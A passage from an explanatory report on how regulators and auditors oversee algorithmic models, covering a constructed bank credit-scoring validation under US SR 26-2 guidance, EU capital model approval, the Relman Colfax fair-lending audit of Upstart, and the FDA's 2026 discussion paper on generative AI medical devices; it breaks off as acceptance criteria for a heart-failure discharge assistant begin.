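When a monitor can switch from the network to a backup, their failure rates can be multiplied to reach the one in a billion target only if the failures are independent. In that case, a network that fails once in 10,000 hours and a backup that fails once in 100,000 should both fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can't establish independence at such low failure rates, even for programs that separate teams wrote. In a collision avoidance system, the network and the backup may also rely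 on the same position reports from the other aircraft, so a single wrong report could cause both to fail.

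## A bank's credit scoring model: checked by the bank, examined by the supervisor

A credit scoring model estimates the chance that a borrower will fail to repay a loan. No authority approves a US bank's model before the bank uses it, though government examiners later look at how well the bank manages its models.

Banks and examiners use guidance that the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued on April 17, 2026. The guidance, known as SR 26-2 after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter, replaced SR 11-7, which had guided banks since 2011.

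The bank, model and figures in this example are fictional, but the steps come from the two guidance documents. The bank has $200 billion in assets, including $6 billion in personal loans. It scores applicants with a logistic regression and wants to replace it with a machine-learned model that combines several hundred decision trees.

### Purpose, inventory and materiality

The developers begin by stating the model's purpose, which is to estimate the probability that an applicant for a personal loan of up to $40,000 will fall at least 90 days behind on payments within a year. This statement functions much like a medical device's intended use. If the bank later wants to score small businesses with the same model, SR 26-2 recommends further analysis of the new use and its limits. An FDA-regulated company would probably need a new submission for a change like that, but the bank makes the decision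 itself.

SR 26-2 covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. This includes the new model but not generative or agentic AI. A fixed rule that rejects anyone with a bankruptcy in the past two years is not a model under this definition.

The bank then enters the model in its inventory, a register of the models it is developing or using. The entry lists the model's purpose, inputs, owner, restrictions and validation dates. It also shows that one of the inputs, a credit score from an outside vendor, also feeds the bank's credit card model and its loan-loss forecasting model. An error in that score could distort all three models. SR 26-2 calls this aggregate risk, and a review of each model on its own could miss it.

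Next, the bank decides how much scrutiny the model needs by considering its materiality together with its inherent risk. Under SR 26-2, materiality depends on the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much its output affects the business. Inherent risk rises with complexity, doubtful assumptions and poor data. A complex model used to decide on billions of dollars in loans ranks high on both. For a model that forecasts how many people will phone the call center, the bank might only monitor performance and check whether the model has become more important.

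### Does the model make sense?

The developers train the model on loans made from 2021 to 2023. They test it on other loans from the same years, and then on 10,000 loans from 2024, whose one-year outcomes were complete by the end of 2025. The second test, called out-of-time testing, is more demanding because a model can learn patterns that hold only in the years it was trained on. In 2021, for example, pandemic aid helped many people keep up with their payments.

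The new model's AUC is 0.83 on loans from the training years and 0.79 on the 2024 loans, compared with 0.74 for the old scorecard on the 2024 loans. This comparison somewhat favors the new model, because the bank had already used the old scorecard to screen out the applicants with the riskiest scores, so the old scores vary less among the remaining borrowers.

A separate team of validators then assesses the model's conceptual soundness, that is, whether its design, data and assumptions are reasonable. They can't follow several hundred trees by hand. SR 26-2 states that measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models may be more practical than a theoretical analysis, so the validators change one input at a time. They find that an applicant's predicted risk falls when existing debt rises from $30,000 to $35,000. Few borrowers in the training data had debts of that size, and the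 model learned a pattern that arose by chance. The developers retrain it with a constraint that more debt can never lower the predicted risk, and the AUC stays at 0.79.

The validators also notice that the new model would accept some applicants whom the old scorecard would have rejected. The bank has no repayment records for such people, so none of the tests cover them. The validators limit these loans to $5,000 each until the first results come in.

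### Predicted and observed defaults

Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what really happened. The validators sort the 2024 loans by predicted risk and divide them into five equal bands:

| Score band | Loans | Predicted default rate | Predicted defaults | Observed defaults | Observed default rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (lowest risk) | 2,000 | 0.5% | 10 | 9 | 0.5% |
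| 2 | 2,000 | 1.0% | 20 | 22 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 2,000 | 2.5% | 50 | 53 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 5.0% | 100 | 108 | 5.4% |
| 5 (highest risk) | 2,000 | 12.0% | 240 | 288 | 14.4% |
| Total | 10,000 | 4.2% | 420 | 480 | 4.8% |

The table is enough for a rough check of the AUC. The 480 borrowers who defaulted and the 9,520 who didn't form 4,569,600 pairs of one defaulter and one good borrower. The 288 defaulters in band 5 rank above all 7,808 good borrowers in the other bands and tie with the 1,712 in their own. Counting each tie as half, they contribute 288 × (7,808 + 856) = 2,495,232 correctly ranked pairs. The same calculation for all five bands gives 3,572,800 pairs, or an AUC of 0.78. The exact AUC is slightly higher, at 0.79, because the full scores also rank borrowers within each band.

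The ranking is good, but the model predicts too few defaults in band 5. If the true default rate there were 12%, the number of defaults would vary by chance with a standard deviation of:

√(2,000 × 0.12 × 0.88) ≈ 14.5

If the prediction of 240 defaults is right, the actual number will fall within 1.96 standard deviations of it, between 212 and 268, about 95% of the time. The observed 288 is well outside that range. In band 4 the range is 81 to 119, so 108 defaults are compatible with the prediction. These ranges assume that borrowers default independently. In a recession many default together, so the true ranges are wider.

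The bank sets interest rates according to predicted risk, so it would charge the borrowers in band 5 too little. If each default costs $6,000, the 48 extra defaults would add $288,000 in losses. The validators therefore refuse to approve the model until the developers recalibrate it.

The developers multiply the predictions in band 5 by 1.2, which raises the average to 14.4%. The validators then test both versions on fresh loans from early 2025. Of 1,000 loans in band 5, 141 default. The original version predicted 120 defaults and the recalibrated version predicted 144. The validators approve the recalibrated version.

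### Effective challenge and internal audit

The lending department would have had little reason to look for this problem. A model that underestimates risk makes more applicants look acceptable, and managers' bonuses may depend on how much they lend. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the main text of SR 11-7, warned that people who use a model are less likely to question results that benefit them.

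This is why effective challenge requires validators with enough expertise to find the problem in band 5, enough independence to report it, and enough standing to delay the launch. The 2011 guidance recommended tying their pay to the quality of their reviews. Validators whose bonuses depend on the lending department may accept weak explanations even if they work in a different office.

Internal audit checks whether the review process works, without recalculating the AUC. Auditors might check that the validators finished before the launch, that someone followed up on their objection to band 5, and that the system enforces the $5,000 limit. They also check whether the inventory is complete, because a model missing from it won't be validated.

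Government examiners arrive after these decisions. An examiner could pick the personal loan model from the inventory and trace the band 5 problem from the validation report to the recalibrated version, much as a notified body's auditor would.

### A population stability index over five bands

Once the model is in use, the bank has to wait a year to find out which borrowers default. It can find out much sooner whether it is lending to different kinds of people. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of borrowers in each score band with the share at the time of testing. With qⱼ for the original share in band j and Pⱼ for the current share:

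PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ ÷ qⱼ)

Each term is zero if the share hasn't changed and positive if it has moved in either direction. After three months the bank has made 4,000 loans with the new model:

| Score band | Share in test | Share of new loans | Difference | ln(new ÷ test) | Contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (lowest risk) | 20% | 12% | −0.08 | −0.511 | 0.041 |
| 2 | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.014 |
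| 3 | 20% | 18% | −0.02 | −0.105 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 20% | 22% | 0.02 | 0.095 | 0.002 |
| 5 (highest risk) | 20% | 33% | 0.13 | 0.501 | 0.065 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0 | | 0.124 |

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the usual thresholds. A PSI below 0.1 indicates no substantial change, a PSI from 0.1 to 0.25 indicates a small change, and a PSI of 0.25 or more indicates a substantial change. This bank's policy requires an investigation when the PSI is between 0.1 and 0.25, and a decision on whether to recalibrate or replace the model when it is 0.25 or more. The PSI here is 0.124, so the bank keeps using the model and looks for the cause of the change.

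The bank first confirms that its approval rules have not changed. It then finds that many of the new borrowers came through a price comparison website it recently joined. The change in the mix of borrowers matters even if the model is still accurate. The recalibrated model predicts a default rate of 6.5% for the new mix, up from 4.7% for the mix in the test. The bank may need to set aside more money for losses or lend less through the website.

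The PSI can't show whether the model is accurate for these new borrowers, so the bank uses the share of borrowers who miss one of their first payments as an early warning. In band 5, 36 of the 600 borrowers from the website (6%) have missed a payment, compared with 29 of the other 720 (4%). A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so it is weak evidence of a problem. But checking the website's band 5 applicants by hand is cheap, so the bank does it until it has more data.

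The thresholds are rules of thumb. The critical review notes that the PSI values that would be statistically surprising depend on the sample size and the number of bands. With 4,000 new loans in five bands, chance alone would push the PSI above about 0.003 only one time in twenty. With 100 new loans, that limit would be about 0.1 for five bands and about 0.17 for ten. A small lender that used the standard thresholds could therefore investigate many changes that were just noise. The formula also gives an infinite result if a band is empty in one of the two groups being compared.

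The PSI can also miss a rise in defaults that affects every type of borrower, as in a recession. Fair4All Finance's *RM09 Model Monitoring* (2024), a British guide for lenders, therefore gives separate worked examples for discrimination, accuracy and stability. "Discrimination" means how well a model separates good borrowers from bad ones, not whether it treats protected groups unfairly, which is tested separately.

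The bank can also learn from overrides, cases in which employees reject the model's recommendation. If the loans they approve against that recommendation perform well, the model may be missing something an experienced lender can recognize. The 2011 guidance treated frequent or consistently successful overrides as a sign that a model needed revision.

### When the bank can't see the code

Banks often buy all or part of a credit model. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007) describes banks that use generic, partly customized or fully custom models and set their own cut-off scores based on how much risk they want to take. Two banks using the same model can therefore make very different decisions.

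In the constructed case, the vendor won't reveal how it calculates the credit score that the model uses as an input. The validators can still do outcomes analysis, because it needs only the vendor's scores and the bank's repayment records. They can also compare the score with a competitor's, or submit artificial credit histories that differ in one fact. If one late payment from six years ago changes the score more than three recent ones do, they should ask the vendor to explain.

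These tests can't fully replace access to the code. The vendor might change its formula between the bank's checks, or the formula might handle a rare type of credit history badly. The 2011 guidance told banks to require evidence from the vendor about the product's development, testing and limitations, and to have a plan in case the product became unavailable. SR 26-2 keeps the principle that banks should understand, validate and monitor vendor models, but gives less detail on how.

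This arrangement also repeats a lot of work. If 200 banks buy the same credit score, each is responsible for validating it, and a small bank may have little power to make the vendor answer its questions. The maker of a medical device, by contrast, submits its evidence to the FDA once, and the agency can insist on seeing more.

### What changed in 2026

Banks that followed SR 11-7 would have recognized the steps in the constructed case. The new guidance differs mainly in how many banks and models it covers and how much freedom it gives banks. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick, describes most of these differences.

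| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks for which it is most relevant | $1 billion or more in assets | Over $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Only complex methods, and no longer those based on mathematical theories alone |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
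| Independence of validators | Detailed advice on separation, pay and authority | Rigor of the review matters more than organizational structure |
| Departing from the guidance | No statement that departures were acceptable | No supervisory criticism |

The guidance can also be relevant to a bank below $30 billion if it relies heavily on complex models. The agencies removed detailed passages on early warning measures, overrides and checks of computer code, but banks can still use these methods. According to its *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and its examiners' handbook on model risk.

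SR 26-2 states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not. The qualifier matters because, according to a footnote in SR 26-2, the agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of the law or to "unsafe or unsound practices".

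If the bank in the example skipped an annual review, an examiner could not criticize it just for departing from the guidance. The examiner would have a much stronger case for criticizing it if the bank knew that band 5 borrowers defaulted more often than the model predicted, kept lending to them at the old interest rates and suffered heavy losses.

### The arguments over looser guidance

Supporters of the change say that examiners treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law. Davis Polk, another law firm, says they did so for years, and that many people considered the guidance too prescriptive but unclear in important places. Orrick reports similar complaints, especially about community banks. The OCC had already told those banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

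A fixed schedule can also waste effort. A bank with 1,500 models that spends 40 hours a year reviewing each one needs 60,000 hours, the work of about 30 full-time employees. If 900 of the models are immaterial and need only 5 hours each, the bank could save 31,500 hours a year. It could use that time to review models like the one for personal loans, or it could cut about half of its reviewers.

The main argument against the change is that it weakens validators' position inside the bank. Under the 2011 guidance, a validator who wanted to delay a profitable model could warn that examiners would object to skipping a step. The head of lending can now reply that departing from the guidance has no consequences by itself. SR 26-2 still calls for validators with enough independence and standing, but that is a weaker protection if examiners can't criticize a bank for ignoring it.

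A supervisor that waits for an unsafe practice may also act too late. The 2011 guidance stressed that validation is particularly important in good economic times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic. Banks will also find it easiest at those times to decide that a review isn't urgent.

Differences between banks could also make supervision harder. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) credits SR 11-7 with a shared vocabulary that made model risk comparable across institutions. The paper doesn't predict that this benefit will disappear, since it says SR 26-2 preserves the need for validation, monitoring and controls. But if one bank reviews its default models every year and another every four years, an examiner will find it harder to compare their results.

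The higher size threshold is reasonable if each small bank uses different models, but less so when hundreds of them depend on the same vendor, because one error could then affect far more loans than any one bank makes.

There is little evidence yet on which side is right. Loans banks made just after the guidance came out will not have a full year of outcomes until spring 2027, and a period of low unemployment could hide weak models for much longer. The case for dropping the annual review of minor models is strong. The agencies' case for playing down organizational independence is weaker, because the lending department has the same incentives as in 2011.

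### Capital models need permission

A bank also needs capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors are affected. In the European Union, a bank that wants to calculate its capital requirement with its own model must first get its supervisor's permission.

A bank's minimum capital depends on its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. Suppose an EU bank has €10 billion in personal loans. With a standard risk weight of 75% and a minimum requirement of 8%, it needs €600 million in capital for them. If its own model produces an average risk weight of 60%, it needs €480 million.

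The bank therefore has a direct incentive to underestimate defaults when it calculates capital. An optimistic model frees €120 million immediately, and depositors or taxpayers may bear part of the cost if the bank fails. If the bank uses an optimistic model to choose borrowers, it bears most of the losses itself. This difference is a good reason to let banks approve their own lending models but not their own capital models.

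The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. According to the ECB (2025), these banks used internal models to calculate about 60%, or roughly €3.7 trillion, of their risk-weighted exposures for credit risk in June 2024. After permitting a bank to use a model, the ECB continues to monitor the model and can investigate it.

In July 2025 the ECB added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models, which explains how the ECB interprets EU law when it assesses banks' models. Cornaglia, of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, notes in *The evolving European credit risk regulatory landscape after CRR3* (2026) that this was the first time the ECB had set out expectations for machine learning in these models. A bank must be able to explain its model adequately, and the model's performance must justify its complexity. In the constructed case, AUC rises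 from 0.74 to 0.79, which would be much easier to defend than a rise to 0.745.

According to Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026), a consulting firm's summary, validators should test performance on out-of-time data. They should also check whether the results depend on random choices made during training, for example by retraining the model ten times with different random starting points. Even if the AUC hardly changed, many borrowers might move to another risk band, which would be hard to explain to them or to a supervisor. The bank should also record these random choices and the order of the training data so that others can reproduce the model.

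Some methods for explaining a complex model are themselves models and can be wrong. The ECB expects banks to assess them at least once a year. It also expects internal auditors to examine complex machine-learned models in depth, usually every year. The ECB kept both expectations when it updated the guide in June 2026.

A bank must use its model's ratings in its lending and risk management, not just to reduce its capital requirement, and it needs three years of such use before it can get approval. This gives the ECB a record to examine and makes it harder for a bank to pass off a model that is useless for lending as a good measure of risk.

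The disadvantage is that changes take longer. In the US case, the developers could correct band 5 as soon as the bank's own validators agreed. A material change to an EU capital model needs the ECB's permission, and the bank is then normally expected to introduce it within three months. Cornaglia lists several proposals from the industry, such as judging a model's faults by their importance to the whole bank and giving the ECB's regular supervisory teams a larger say in whether a change needs an on-site investigation. The ECB (2026) plans to publish a revised guide to its investigations by the end of 2026.

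## Upstart's lending model: an outside fairness audit

A credit model can predict defaults accurately and still reject a much larger share of Black applicants than white ones. US lenders usually test for such gaps in private. The lending company Upstart is a rare exception. The civil rights law firm Relman Colfax audited its model and published four reports, all titled *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*, the first in 2021.

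Upstart runs an online platform through which partner banks make consumer loans. Its machine-learned model predicts whether an applicant will default or repay early. Another program turns the predictions into an interest rate, and the applicant gets an offer if the rate is within at least one eligible bank's limit. The model uses education as well as credit history, and Upstart says including education helps people who have borrowed little before.

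### From a complaint about colleges to an audit

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published Upstart's quotes for a $30,000 loan to applicants who differed only in their college. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart replied that the group had collected its 26 quotes over two and a half months, and that changes to the model and to the credit report behind the quotes explained about half of the differences. The group stood by its findings.

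When Democratic senators asked about education data, Upstart said it grouped schools by the test scores of incoming students. More than 95% of historically Black colleges fell in the bottom half of its ranking. Upstart then switched to graduates' average income, with an adjustment for schools where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group. Suppose graduates of these schools earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other schools earn $50,000. A minority-serving school whose graduates average $44,000 is 10% above its group's average, so the model treats it like a school in the other group whose graduates average $55,000.

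The audit began after these changes, and Relman Colfax did not test their effect, so the audit's results can't establish whether the original complaint was right.

### What the auditor could see and what it could not compel

Upstart signed the agreement on December 1, 2020 with the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization. Under the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), Upstart would pay up to $1.75 million for the audit. Companies also pay the notified bodies that examine them, but here Upstart's critics had a say in choosing the auditor. The fee could not depend on the findings, Upstart could not dismiss the auditor without good cause, and the auditor had the final word on disputed passages in its reports.

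The auditor got data on individual loans, but Upstart did not have to reveal source code or details of its algorithms beyond what the auditor considered necessary. For some early tests, the auditor worked with generic labels instead of the variables' real names. It also built a copy of the model for its experiments and planned to check promising results inside Upstart's own systems. According to Relman Colfax's final report (2024), these safeguards made testing much slower than a company's internal testing.

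The public reports could not include Upstart's specific results on any test. Upstart promised to adopt the auditor's recommendations within a commercially reasonable time, but nobody could sue to enforce that promise. If Upstart refused, the two organizations could only end the agreement and regain the right to sue over discrimination, which they had given up while the agreement was in force.

### The no-action letters

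Upstart already had a no-action letter from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that enforces many consumer credit laws. In the letter, sent in 2017, the agency said it had no present intention of acting against Upstart's automated model under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. The letter was not an approval, and the agency remained free to investigate (CFPB, 2017). Upstart later reported that its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at interest rates averaging 16% lower. The CFPB published these results but did not replicate them.

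A second letter, in November 2020, came with more conditions. Upstart had to test for differences between groups, look for less discriminatory models and notify the CFPB before making significant changes.

In April 2022 Upstart told the CFPB that it wanted to add many new variables. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022), the CFPB asked for more time to review them, and Upstart asked to end its no-action letter early so that it could respond quickly to the market. The agency terminated the letter in June. An FDA change control plan avoids this kind of delay by settling the permitted changes and their tests in advance.

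### Measuring gaps when nobody records race

Outside mortgage lending, US lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race or sex, so auditors have to estimate them. Relman Colfax's second report (2021) describes a method that calculates the probability of each race from a person's surname and address. Someone with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counts as half in each group. The method assigns sex from first names, but only when the probability is at least 80%. The race estimates were too unreliable for Native American and multiracial applicants, so the audit could not test for gaps affecting them.

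The adverse impact ratio compares approval rates:

adverse impact ratio = approval rate of the protected group ÷ approval rate of the comparison group

Suppose a lender approves 3,000 of 5,000 white applicants (60%) and 510 of 1,000 Black applicants (51%). The ratio of the Black approval rate to the white approval rate is 0.51 ÷ 0.60 = 0.85. At the white approval rate, the lender would have approved 600 Black applicants, 90 more than it did.

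The auditor looked for an alternative model only if a gap was both large enough to matter and unlikely to be due to chance. For approvals, the first condition meant a ratio below 0.90. That is stricter than the 0.80 often used in employment cases, partly because it is easier to change an automated model and measure the effect than to redesign a hiring test. For the second condition, the difference had to exceed two standard deviations. The overall approval rate in the example is 58.5%, so one standard deviation is:

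√[0.585 × 0.415 × (1 ÷ 1,000 + 1 ÷ 5,000)] ≈ 0.017

The gap of 0.09 is 5.3 standard deviations, so it meets both conditions. With a tenth as many applicants and the same approval rates, the gap would be 1.7 standard deviations, and the auditor would not look for an alternative.

The ratio can also hide large differences in rejection rates. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92, even though people in the second group are five times as likely to be rejected.

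The auditor compared interest rates using the standardized mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation across all applicants. For example, if Black applicants get an average rate of 22% and white applicants 20.5%, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, the result is 0.25, below the auditor's threshold of 0.30.

In data from early 2021, late 2021 and early 2022, the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. The reports don't give the exact ratios. Women had lower approval rates than men, and Hispanic applicants had lower approval rates than white applicants in 2022, but these gaps did not cross the threshold, and neither did any gap in interest rates. Upstart called the approval gaps for Black applicants "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News'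 *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

The auditor chose not to adjust these figures for creditworthiness, so a gap was a reason to look for a better model, not proof of illegal discrimination. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024) argue in *Modernizing Fair Lending* that judging fairness by equal outcomes alone overlooks differences in how accurately a model predicts creditworthiness for each group. For example, a lender could approve Black and white applicants at the same rate but be much worse at recognizing which Black applicants will repay. Upstart does test whether its model overestimates one group's risk of default. But a model can be equally accurate for two groups and still approve them at very different rates, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

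### Testing for proxies

Lenders may not use race or a close proxy for it as an input. The auditor defined a close proxy as a variable that improves the model's predictions solely or largely because it is correlated with a protected characteristic. To look for proxies, the auditor trained simpler models to predict race, sex and age from Upstart's inputs, and compared them with guesses based only on the size of each group. It scored both with F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found, and has a maximum of 1.

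| Characteristic predicted | F1 from group sizes alone | Best F1 with Upstart's inputs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 |
| Age 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 |

The auditor concluded that the inputs were not strong predictors of race or sex, though it did not say how large an increase in F1 would have changed that conclusion. Age was different, since many credit variables measure how long someone has had an account. In a further test, described in Relman Colfax's third report (2022), the auditor trained Upstart's model separately on borrowers under 62 and on older ones. The age-related variables still improved predictions within at least one of these groups, so they were not solely proxies for age.

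These tests could not detect proxies that a machine-learned model creates internally by combining its inputs, so the auditor could not rule them out. Such a combination can closely track race even if each input looks harmless.

### The search for a less discriminatory model

Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be illegal even if nobody intends to discriminate. A court first asks whether the practice disproportionately harms a protected group, then whether it serves a legitimate business need. If it does, the court asks whether a less discriminatory alternative would also meet that need. The auditor assumed that predicting defaults and early repayment was a legitimate need and focused on the third question.

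An automated search retrained the model with many combinations of Upstart's variables and training settings, and measured each version's accuracy and approval gaps. The auditor would reject a model that helped Black applicants but created a new gap of practical importance for another group.

The auditor focused on two of the resulting models. Upstart measures accuracy with a confidential error score, where lower is better.

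| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Error score | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Adverse impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, at least 0.90 |
| Loans accepted by borrowers | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The auditor would probably have recommended Model 2, which was essentially as good as Upstart's model at predicting defaults. Model 4 missed more defaulters but flagged fewer people who would repay. The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing predictions are exactly right, which the auditor knew was false.

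Upstart updated its model before the auditor finished, so a recommendation to adopt Model 2 would have been out of date. The auditor instead recommended that Upstart run the same kind of search whenever it changed the model.

### The dispute over lost accuracy

Upstart adopted nearly all of the auditor's recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold. The two sides could not agree on how much accuracy an alternative model could lose and still be acceptable.

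Their methods can give opposite answers from the same results. Suppose testers divide past loans into five parts and measure each model's error on every part:

| Part | Existing model | Alternative | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 480 | 484 | 4 |
| 2 | 490 | 496 | 6 |
| 3 | 500 | 505 | 5 |
| 4 | 510 | 514 | 4 |
| 5 | 520 | 526 | 6 |
| Average | 500 | 505 | 5 |

The auditor first estimates the uncertainty in the existing model's average score. The model's five scores have a standard deviation of 15.8, so the standard error of their average is 15.8 ÷ √5 ≈ 7. The alternative's average of 505 is within one standard error of the existing model's average (493 to 507), so the auditor would accept the alternative.

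Upstart's method compares the models part by part. The differences are all close to 5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.8 to 6.2. The alternative is clearly less accurate, so Upstart would reject it.

Upstart has the better method for testing whether one model is more accurate than another, because some parts of the data are harder for both models to predict and comparing the two cancels this out. Upstart also argued that it depends on outside lenders and investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy. Its practice partly supports this, since it typically updates its model for an improvement of as little as 1 point. It would therefore be odd to treat a loss of 4.8 points as meaningless.

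The auditor replied that a real difference can still be too small to matter to the business. In one experiment, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This evidence is useful but weaker than it looks, because the auditor had used data from later loans to choose the alternative's variables. The auditor also said that some other lenders accept larger losses of accuracy than it was proposing.

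Existing models are optimized for accuracy, so a fairer alternative will often be at least slightly less accurate. The auditor warned that if companies reject every such alternative, even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart said its stricter approach could still reduce gaps substantially, but the auditor did not verify this.

The auditor was right that some loss should be acceptable, but its limit is hard to defend as a measure of what matters to a business because it depended on how testers divided the data. The limit was 10 points with five parts and would have been about 5 with 15, although the loss a lender can afford would be the same in both cases. Agreeing beforehand on an acceptable loss of profit would be a more direct approach, but the two sides would still have to negotiate the amount.

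### Giving reasons for a rejection

US lenders must give rejected applicants the specific main reasons for the decision, or tell them they can request those reasons. "Your score was too low" is not enough. With a traditional scorecard, the lender can list the factors that lowered the applicant's score the most.

A complex model has no such list. Suppose a model predicts a 4% risk of default for most people but 14% for those who have both high debts and a new job. Removing either factor would bring the risk back to 4%, so each seems to account for the whole increase. SHAP, a common method for explaining predictions, would assign 5 percentage points to each. A notice that listed both factors would be accurate, but the applicant wouldn't learn that changing either one would be enough.

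Overlapping variables cause another problem. Upstart has said its model has more than 1,500 variables, and the auditor found that many were nearly identical. If 20 of them describe missed payments in slightly different ways, each may make only a small contribution, and a less important factor could rank first. The lender has to group related variables before it ranks the reasons.

Upstart's model also predicts early repayment, which can reduce investors' profits. In principle, an applicant could get a higher interest rate, and then be rejected, partly because they are likely to repay early. In 2022 the CFPB warned that lenders must give accurate and specific reasons for rejecting an applicant, even when they use a complex model.

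### Federal retreat and state enforcement

The auditor's argument about alternative models relied on the disparate impact doctrine, which the federal government has since largely abandoned in lending. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. That November the CFPB proposed removing the doctrine from its Equal Credit Opportunity Act rules, and it finalized the change in April 2026. Intentional discrimination is still illegal, including the use of close proxies for protected traits. For housing loans, a 2015 Supreme Court decision allows disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. But for most personal loans like those on Upstart's platform, a lender that rejects an alternative like Model 2 now has much less reason to fear federal action.

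States can still act, as Massachusetts did in July 2025, when the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the state's attorney general. She alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at an applicant's college. In 2014, the FDIC had prohibited another student lender, Sallie Mae, from using such rates. No court ruled on the allegations against Earnest, but the company had to set up controls and testing for its models and report to the attorney general, who can go to court if it doesn't comply.

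## Generative and general-purpose models before the same regulators

The systems described so far return a diagnosis, a score, an altitude or one of a few maneuvers. A large language model accepts anything a user types and can answer the same question differently each time. The most detailed attempt to fit such models into an existing regulatory system is the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper the agency released on August 18, 2026.

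The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices sets no policy. The agency describes it as neither draft nor final guidance, and it creates no expectations about the evidence companies must submit. The FDA also left open whether it would need new legal powers. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), formal policy could be months or years away. After the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices, in 2019, key guidance took years, and policy developed in the meantime through decisions on individual products.

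### Two axes of risk

The FDA is considering a grid for ranking risk. One axis is how independently a function acts, from giving general information, to directing someone toward an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists some of the FDA's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain ranks high, although both only provide information. Among software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat ranks below ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

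A company can't lower the risk with cautious wording alone. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an answer less directive. A chatbot may also start with general information and become more directive as the conversation goes on, so testers have to examine whole conversations.

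Covington points out that the FDA does not explain which generative functions count as medical devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to device classes I, II and III.

### Exams first, then supervised practice

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to generative devices, similar to the way doctors are assessed. The company would first run the device through benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases, and then confirm the results under clinical conditions. Examiners likewise test a doctor on a sample of skills, since they can't test every patient the doctor will meet, and supervisors then watch the doctor at work.

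The benchmarks would cover safety, clinical skill and whether performance holds up across different users and wordings. Agents, which plan and carry out several steps by themselves, would face extra tests. Testers might check whether an agent detects that another program has returned an error, and whether it stops for human approval before doing something irreversible. Small error rates add up over several steps. An agent that gets each of five independent steps right 98% of the time completes all five correctly only about 90% of the time.

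For clinical confirmation, the FDA lists five methods, which Innolitics describes in order of increasing rigor and exposure of patients:

- running the device on inputs from past patients
- shadow deployment, in which the device runs in a working clinic but nobody acts on its outputs
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
- review of real cases by clinicians
- a prospective study, sometimes with randomization

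The company would test the finished product rather than the underlying model alone. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the instructions given to the model, the documents it retrieves, its guardrails and the user interface can all change how the product performs.

### A discharge-advice assistant

Suppose a company builds an assistant for adults who have just gone home after treatment for heart failure. For 30 days it answers typed questions about the patient's discharge letter and advises when to call the ward or an ambulance. It runs on a language model that the company licenses from another developer.

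Explaining what a tablet is for would rank low on both axes. Advice to stay at home would rank much higher, because a patient whose lungs are filling with fluid could die if they followed it. The risk assessment therefore has to cover the most dangerous thing the assistant might plausibly tell a patient, even if most questions are about salt and exercise.

The engineers then write acceptance criteria:

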